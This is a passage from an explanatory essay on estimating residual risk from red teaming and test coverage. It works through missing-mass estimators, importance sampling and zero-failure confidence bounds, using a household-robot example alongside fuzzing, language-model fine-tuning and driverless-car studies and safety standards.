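Red teaming breaks the assumption that the probabilities stay the same, because a good search uses what it has found to find more. The fuzzer in the JPEG example did this by keeping every input that had taken a new path and making altered copies of it. After about five hours, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000. Then the fuzzer suddenly found many more, and after a week it had found 5,392. Any estimate from the first five hours would have been far too optimistic.

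The chance of finding a particular error rises during the search, so early results understate what later ones will find. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias, analyses it mathematically and proposes two new classes of estimators that account for it. Böhme's earlier work found that the bias fades as discoveries become rarer, but this happened over many millions of inputs, whereas Q-DEG, the search for difficult robot scenes, had 3,200 runs for each method.

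The formula is meaningless for some highly systematic searches. Böhme excludes tools that design every input to do something new. For example, if the kitchen testers run each of the 96 cells once and treat the cells as classes, all 96 are singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 100% even though every cell has been tested.

Counting repeated runs as separate tests causes the opposite error. Suppose testers run 20 test cases 50 times each and enter n = 1,000 when n should be 20. A test case that always causes harm will do so 50 times, so there may be no singletons, in which case the estimate is zero even though the testers have tried only 20 situations. An estimate of zero never proves that no hazards remain, even when n is correct.

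When a language model writes the tests, f₁/n estimates the chance that the model's next instruction will reveal a new kind of harm. If the model never mentions pets, its tests will never reveal that the robot runs over cats. The problem is worse when the attacks are repetitive. If an attacker writes 1,000 versions of one successful attack, no kind of harm appears exactly once and the estimate is again zero, so less varied attacks can make the robot look safer.

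The estimate also leaves out any harm that the testers' software cannot recognise. In a simulator that does not model temperature, the scalded hand and the scorched cloth would both count as "no harm", and the estimate would drop to 0.1%.

### What counts as one kind of harm

The number of singletons depends on how finely the testers sort the results. If they record which dish broke and how, all 24 broken dishes could become separate kinds of harm, and the estimate would rise from 0.3% to 2.7%. If they use only three broad kinds (injury to a person, injury to an animal and damage to property), the cat's injury is the only singleton and the estimate falls to 0.1%.

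All the figures are valid, but they measure slightly different things. The estimate with broad classes is the chance of finding a new kind of victim, while the estimate with fine classes also includes new ways to break a plate. Testers should fix the classes before seeing the results, because otherwise they can choose classes that produce the estimate they want.

One run can also cause several kinds of harm, which complicates the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes the same problem in software, where one input passes through many pieces of code. In its example, the hundredth input is the first to enter a rarely used part of a program. The number of singletons, f₁, jumps from 4 to 1,021, so f₁/n becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

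Their remedy is to count the tests that contain at least one singleton, instead of the singletons. In the kitchen example, three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 3%. If the robot had scalded a hand and scorched a cloth in the same test, the count would be two instead of three. On eight real programs, the median error of this version was a fifth of the original estimator's, and it was also more accurate when the fuzzer adapted its search.

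### Reweighting a biased search

Testers can try to correct for a biased search by giving each result a weight, a method called importance sampling. If q(x) is how often the search produces test case x and p(x) is how often x occurs in real use, the estimated rate of harm is

(1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the harmful runs

Suppose a tenth of a red team's 1,000 tests put bleach on the tray with a child present, and ten of those 100 tests end in harm. In real use, this situation occurs once in 100,000 commands, so each harmful run gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. The estimated rate of harm is 10 × 0.0001/1,000, or one in a million commands. This matches the introduction, where one such command in ten ended in harm.

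The method requires both p and q, but nobody has measured p for household robots. It also gives no weight to harms that the search never produced. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows that this omission can badly distort an estimate even when both probabilities are known exactly.

They studied a language model, Qwen3-8B, after developers had trained it further to write secure code. Some failures had become so rare that measuring them directly could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. ALE makes the failures common again by reversing the effect of the training. If p_M and p_N are the probabilities that the model assigns to a word fragment before and after the training, the amplified model uses

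log p_α = log p_M + α · (log p_M − log p_N) + constant

Setting α = −1 gives the trained model, and α = 0 gives the earlier one. Larger values exaggerate the difference between them. In the main example, α = 4.5 produced 124 failures in 1,024 attempts.

ALE then estimates the real failure rate from the amplified one. Its main method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly as α falls, and calculates the slope from the probabilities of the sampled failures. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Importance sampling on the same attempts served as a cross-check.

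The two methods differed most on longer code, which could fail in several ways. Reichherzer and colleagues calculated the share of real failures whose form also appeared in the amplified sample. The table gives six of their 12 results for longer code, each as the ratio of the estimated rate to the directly measured rate, so a perfect estimate would be 1.

| Share of real failures with a form in the amplified sample | Straight line | Importance sampling |
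|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Importance sampling worked well when the amplified sample contained nearly all the forms of failure. When it contained none of them, one estimate was more than 70 times too low and another was 11 times too high. The straight-line estimate was more accurate, but it was eight times too low in one case and five times too high in another. It also requires a test for the failure to be defined in advance, so it cannot reveal undefined kinds of harm.

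These results come from one fairly small model and short programming tasks, so the errors may differ in size for robots, but their cause would affect any red team that reweights the failures it finds. Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate the shares in the first column only because they had also collected real failures by direct sampling, which an auditor would use ALE to avoid. The auditor could not have detected the error from the 95% interval either, which ran from 0.008 to 0.02 for the estimate of 0.013, because resampling the same attempts cannot add a form of failure that none of them contained.

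## The argument from coverage to residual risk

Suppose a household robot has run a test in every cell on its testers' list without harming anyone. The testers would like to conclude that it will seldom harm anyone in use. The coverage figure alone cannot support that conclusion. With use grouped into cells, the earlier formula for residual risk becomes

R = Σ wᵢ · hᵢ · sᵢ + w₀ · h₀ · s₀

Here wᵢ is the share of use that falls into cell i, hᵢ and sᵢ are the probability and average severity of harm there, and the last term is for all use outside the list. Coverage measures none of these quantities. To get from full coverage to a low R, the testers need five premises:

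1. The cells include every relevant hazard.
2. The tests in each cell represent the real cases in it.
3. The testers know how often each cell occurs in use.
4. They notice every harm and rate its severity correctly.
5. The robot and its surroundings stay as they were during testing.

### What harmless tests can show

Even if all five premises hold, the strength of the conclusion depends on the number of tests. If a use causes harm with probability h, then n independent tests are all harmless with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of h at which this probability drops to 5%:

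h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

If 100 tests in a cell all turn out harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on that cell's harm rate is about 3%. After a single harmless test, the bound is 95%. A suite with one test per cell therefore has full coverage but puts almost no limit on the harm rate in any cell.

The bound means that a robot with a harm rate above it would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean result. It does not mean that the robot is 95% likely to be safe. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the two in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a review of how carmakers could reduce road testing.

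Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of failing before it has run for as long again. For a kitchen robot that gets 20 commands a day, 400 commands without harm amount to 20 days of use, so the chance of harm in the next 20 days would be about one in two.

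### Four cells and 400 tests

Suppose people's commands fall into four cells and the testers can run 400 tests. They can spread the tests evenly across the cells or in proportion to how often people's commands fall into each one. No test causes harm in either case.

| Kind of command | Share of use | Even suite | Proportional suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes | 70% | 100 tests | 280 tests |
| Food and drink | 20% | 100 tests | 80 tests |
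| Hot or sharp objects | 9% | 100 tests | 36 tests |
| Chemicals and medicines | 1% | 100 tests | 4 tests |
| **95% upper bound on harm, all uses** | | **2.1%** | **0.75%** |

The bound for the even suite comes from the most harmful robot that would still have a 5% chance of passing all 400 tests. That robot does all its harm with dishes, where 100 harmless tests allow a rate of up to 2.95%, so its overall rate is 0.7 × 2.95%, or about 2.1%. The same rate of harm in another cell would make a clean result just as unlikely but add less to the total, because the other cells are rarer. For the proportional suite, the bound is 3/400.

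Both suites have 100% coverage, but one gives a bound nearly three times as high as the other. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, likewise write that the number of tests in each class should be proportional to how often that class occurs in use, and they derive a bound for cases where it isn't.

Suppose that 2% of real use lies outside the four cells. In the worst case every such use causes harm, so the bound for the even suite becomes 0.98 × 2.1% + 2%, or about 4.0%, even though coverage of the list is still 100%. If the testers had instead drawn 400 commands at random from real use, unlisted commands would have been sampled in proportion to how often they occur. The bound would still be 0.75%, and the testers could have calculated it without a list.

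### Hazards missing from the cells

A complete hazard list is most plausible for a robot with a narrow job. In *Bootstrapping confidence*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) consider vehicles easier to develop and assess when they have limited tasks in protected environments, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. For homes, each of the three hazard lists compared earlier lacks a category that another includes.

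Testers can partly repair this premise by estimating how much use falls outside their list. If they draw 1,000 commands at random from robots' logs and every one fits a cell, they can be 97.5% confident that less than 0.37% of use is unlisted. At the same confidence, the bound for the even suite is 2.5%. Adding the two bounds gives about 2.9%, with at least 95% confidence, because the two chances of error add up to at most 5%.

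This check finds commands that fit no cell, but a listed cell can also contain a hazard the check misses. For example, a cat may get under the robot's wheels during an ordinary dish command, such as carrying a plate. Whether the tests reveal that hazard depends on whether cats appear in them as often as in real homes.

### Tests that differ from real cases

Random selection from real cases is the best support for the second premise, because it works even if the robot behaves very differently in similar situations. Testers who write their own cases lose this protection. If all 100 dish tests take place in daylight but a third of real dish commands come after dark, the tests put no limit on the harm rate for those after-dark commands, which make up 23% of all use.

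Even if a red team's cases are harder than those in daily life, a clean result on them is not necessarily more reassuring. A bridge that has carried a lorry can carry a car, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software normally has no identifiable stress factor comparable to weight. When Chang and colleagues tested general vision-language models, openly dangerous requests even led to less harm than ordinary-sounding ones.

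Testers also tend to assume that nothing surprising happens between the positions or speeds they have tried. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this assumption does not hold in general for driving, and a survey they cite found no method that guarantees that it holds.

Drawing cases at random from the logs within each cell would fix most of this, but commands from the same home would still resemble each other, so the tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to include doubts about independence in the calculation, which gives testers a conservative bound without assuming independence.

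### Unknown and changing use

Logs from a large and varied group of homes could support the third premise, though nobody has published such data for household robots. Even good logs can go out of date when a product reaches more customers. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a driverless-car service in San Francisco whose early testing took place in areas where the normal crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars spent more time in dense, riskier districts, so the normal crash rate for the service's mix of areas was more than 30% above the county average.

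An even suite gives some protection against such shifts. Suppose a care home buys the robot, and commands about chemicals and medicines rise from 1% of use to 10%, while the other kinds shrink in proportion. The bound from the proportional suite rises from 0.75% to 5.3%, because only four of its tests were in that cell. The bound from the even suite falls slightly, to 1.9%, and cannot exceed 3% however use shifts among the four cells.

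This is probably the best statistical argument for spreading tests evenly. Bishop (2002) reaches a related result for ordinary programs in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. The theory adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of code runs, and in some cases gives a maximum failure rate that holds for any change in use.

Average risk can also hide differences between homes. A cell that accounts for 1% of use overall may account for 10% in one home and none in another, so risk can be low on average without being low in every home.

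### Harm that nobody notices

Testers can detect a collision or a broken plate fairly reliably. Other harm is harder to see, especially if it happens later. A test may end when the robot puts down the bleach, several minutes before a child reaches for it. If the testers notice only half of all harm, the bound from the proportional suite doubles to 1.5%. They could estimate the share they miss by mixing recordings of known harm into the ones they review.

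They also need a fixed definition of harm. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US road-safety institute IIHS, examined 736 crashes involving automated cars. The researchers judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human drivers' crashes would have made the automated cars look far more dangerous than they were.

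Counting dangerous situations instead of injuries can help testers account for delayed harm and reduce the amount of testing. If one in ten placements of bleach within a child's reach ends in harm, a limit of one harm per million uses allows one dangerous placement per 100,000 uses. Testers would need about 300,000 uses without a dangerous placement, instead of three million without harm. Betschinske and colleagues describe the same method for cars, with separate probabilities for exposure, loss of control and severity. They caution that these probabilities can depend on the system, so testers cannot always reuse them from an earlier product.

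Severity can reverse the ranking of the two suites. In the cell for chemicals and medicines, the even suite's 100 tests are consistent with a harm rate of up to 3%, and the proportional suite's four tests with a rate of up to 53%. If the harm in this cell is a poisoning 10,000 times as bad as a broken mug, the worst case, averaged over all uses, is equivalent to about 3 broken mugs per use for the even suite and about 53 for the proportional suite. Both figures are implausibly high because 400 tests can establish little about rare, severe harm. When severity differs between cells, it makes more sense to allocate tests in proportion to share of use times severity.

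### Updates and repeated attempts

Test results apply only to the robot and surroundings tested. A developer can freeze the software and an employer can keep a workplace unchanged, but red teaming usually leads to repairs, which change the robot. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it could make the system. This is another reason to restart testing with a fresh sample after each change.

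Repeating the test after each repair until the robot passes is also risky. A robot whose harm rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test designed for 95% confidence. If the repairs don't change its harm rate, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. Betschinske and colleagues discuss sequential tests, which let engineers check results as they arrive. These tests limit the chance of accepting an unsafe system only if the engineers set strict enough thresholds.

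### How much testing a low risk requires

Showing that at most one use in a million causes harm requires about three million tests drawn from real use, with no harm in any of them. That bound would still allow 20 harmful events a day across a million homes that each give 20 commands a day.

If each test takes a minute, 100 robots could finish three million tests in three weeks. It would be much harder to reproduce three million situations from real homes, with real people and pets, while keeping the tests representative and safe.

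Stricter targets soon become impossible to demonstrate by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to first failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait about 114 years for a single failure.

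*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

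Since then, Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their condition also requires that nobody died and that the system stayed the same throughout. The evidence on more common harms is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. IIHS separately found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles.

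Waymo's record shows that a company can collect convincing evidence of low risk from real use. But Waymo collected that evidence after it had begun driving without a human at the wheel, so it could not have used the evidence to justify the first driverless trip. Developers of household robots have the same problem, because they can get the best sample of real use only once people have the robot at home.

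Simulation makes it cheaper to run large numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test setup and the check for failures can be trusted. They also reject the idea that their work set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence people require.

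### Whether coverage can make up for missing tests

A developer might argue that thorough coverage justifies more trust than random testing can. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) accept that different kinds of evidence can support each other. But testing adds little support to a claim that goes far beyond the tests. Someone who claims after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours must essentially have believed it beforehand.

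A record of past successes would be one basis for such a belief. If a method succeeded in all n earlier uses, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten household robots had passed a full-coverage suite and then proved acceptably safe in use, the probability for the next robot to pass would be 11/12, or about 92%, provided it was similar enough to the other ten. Nobody has published such a record, and the studies of whether coverage tracks failures give little reason to assume it would be perfect.

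### What the standards ask for

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, requires manufacturers to define a machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, and then identify its hazards and estimate the risk from each. They must first try to reduce risk through design, then through guards and other protective measures, and finally by telling users about the risks that remain. Under the standard, manufacturers evaluate risk by the severity and probability of harm, not by the share of a test space covered.

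ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies this approach to industrial robots and their workplaces. It requires robot manufacturers and installers to check specific protective measures, such as emergency stops and limits on speed or contact force. A force limit can protect people even when the robot receives a command that nobody tested, but it would not prevent the robot from placing bleach on a child's tray, which takes little force.

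ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that sorts scenarios into known and unknown, comes closest to the argument in this section. Developers first set an acceptance criterion, the highest rate of harm they will accept, and then convert it into a validation target, such as a distance to drive without the dangerous behaviour. In one example, an emergency braking system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The distance comes from the same calculation as the bound for harmless tests, so at 95% confidence it is about 3 divided by the acceptable rate.

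The standard sets no minimum confidence level, although raising it from 63% to 99% makes the distance 4.6 times as long. The standard also calls for "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", including unknown scenarios. Coverage is a condition for trusting the test result and does not replace the acceptance criterion. After release, developers must monitor the vehicles and check whether the estimate of residual risk was right.

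UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers can include coverage in that evidence, but the standard does not set a coverage score that would be enough to show that a system is acceptably safe.

None of the four standards appears to accept a coverage percentage alone as evidence of low risk. IEC 61508, a broader standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also says extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

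Betschinske and colleagues examined whether scenario-based testing could replace road driving under ISO 21448. They found that the number of scenarios tested has no direct link to an equivalent distance driven. To replace road driving, a set of scenarios would have to achieve at least the same coverage. They found metrics for coverage, including those by de Gelder and colleagues, but no specific thresholds for how much is sufficient. They also think it is probably impossible to describe scenarios completely enough to include every real-world influence.

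The review assessed ten ways to reduce road testing. All had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. The review identifies research on the precursors of harm as particularly important. One such method estimates the frequency of collisions from how narrowly cars avoid them. Robot testers could similarly record how close a blade comes to a hand, but the estimate would depend on choosing a measure that predicts injury.

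### Coverage as part of a safety case

The strongest argument for using coverage in a safety case is that it shows where evidence is missing. If testers skip one of the four cells, coverage is 75% regardless of which cell they skip. But skipping chemicals and medicines leaves 1% of use untested, while skipping dishes leaves 70% untested. Weighting coverage by use shows this difference. The untested share of use is also the most that the skipped cells can add to the overall probability of harm.

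The same calculation can guide further testing. For each cell, testers can multiply its share of use by severity, divide the result by the number of harmless tests the cell has had, and run the next test in the cell with the highest value. They have to estimate the shares and severities, but writing down the estimates at least lets others dispute them.

Tests in a rare cell can also refute a safety claim. Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses cause harm. Since chemicals and medicines make up 1% of use, the claim implies a harm rate below 1% in that cell. If 5 of 100 representative tests there cause harm, the claim is almost certainly false, because a robot that met it would produce five or more harmful tests less than 0.5% of the time. The four tests in the proportional suite would probably miss the problem, because with a true harm rate of 5% in the cell, all four would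 be harmless about 81% of the time.

Evidence from one cell can refute a claim of safety, but supporting the claim requires a limit on harm in every listed cell and outside the list. Coverage is therefore more useful for challenging such a claim than for establishing it.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For a household robot, a defensible statement could look like this, with invented figures:

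> Version 4.1 carried out 30,000 commands, which the developer drew at random from a month of use in 3,000 homes. Reviewers watched every recording and found no injuries. If the commands are independent and the reviewers missed nothing, the injury rate in similar homes is below 1 in 10,000 commands, with 95% confidence. Separate tests covered 94 of the 96 listed combinations of object, destination, person and wording, and the robot's software blocks the other two. These results do not apply to later versions, to other kinds of homes or to injuries that occur after a recording ends.

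The bound comes entirely from the random sample. The coverage figure shows which listed hazards the developer examined separately, and readers can ask for the results in each cell. At 20 commands a day, the stated bound would allow one injury per home every 500 days. The bound also does not account for severity, so the developer would need a separate and much lower limit for severe injuries, which 30,000 commands could not establish.
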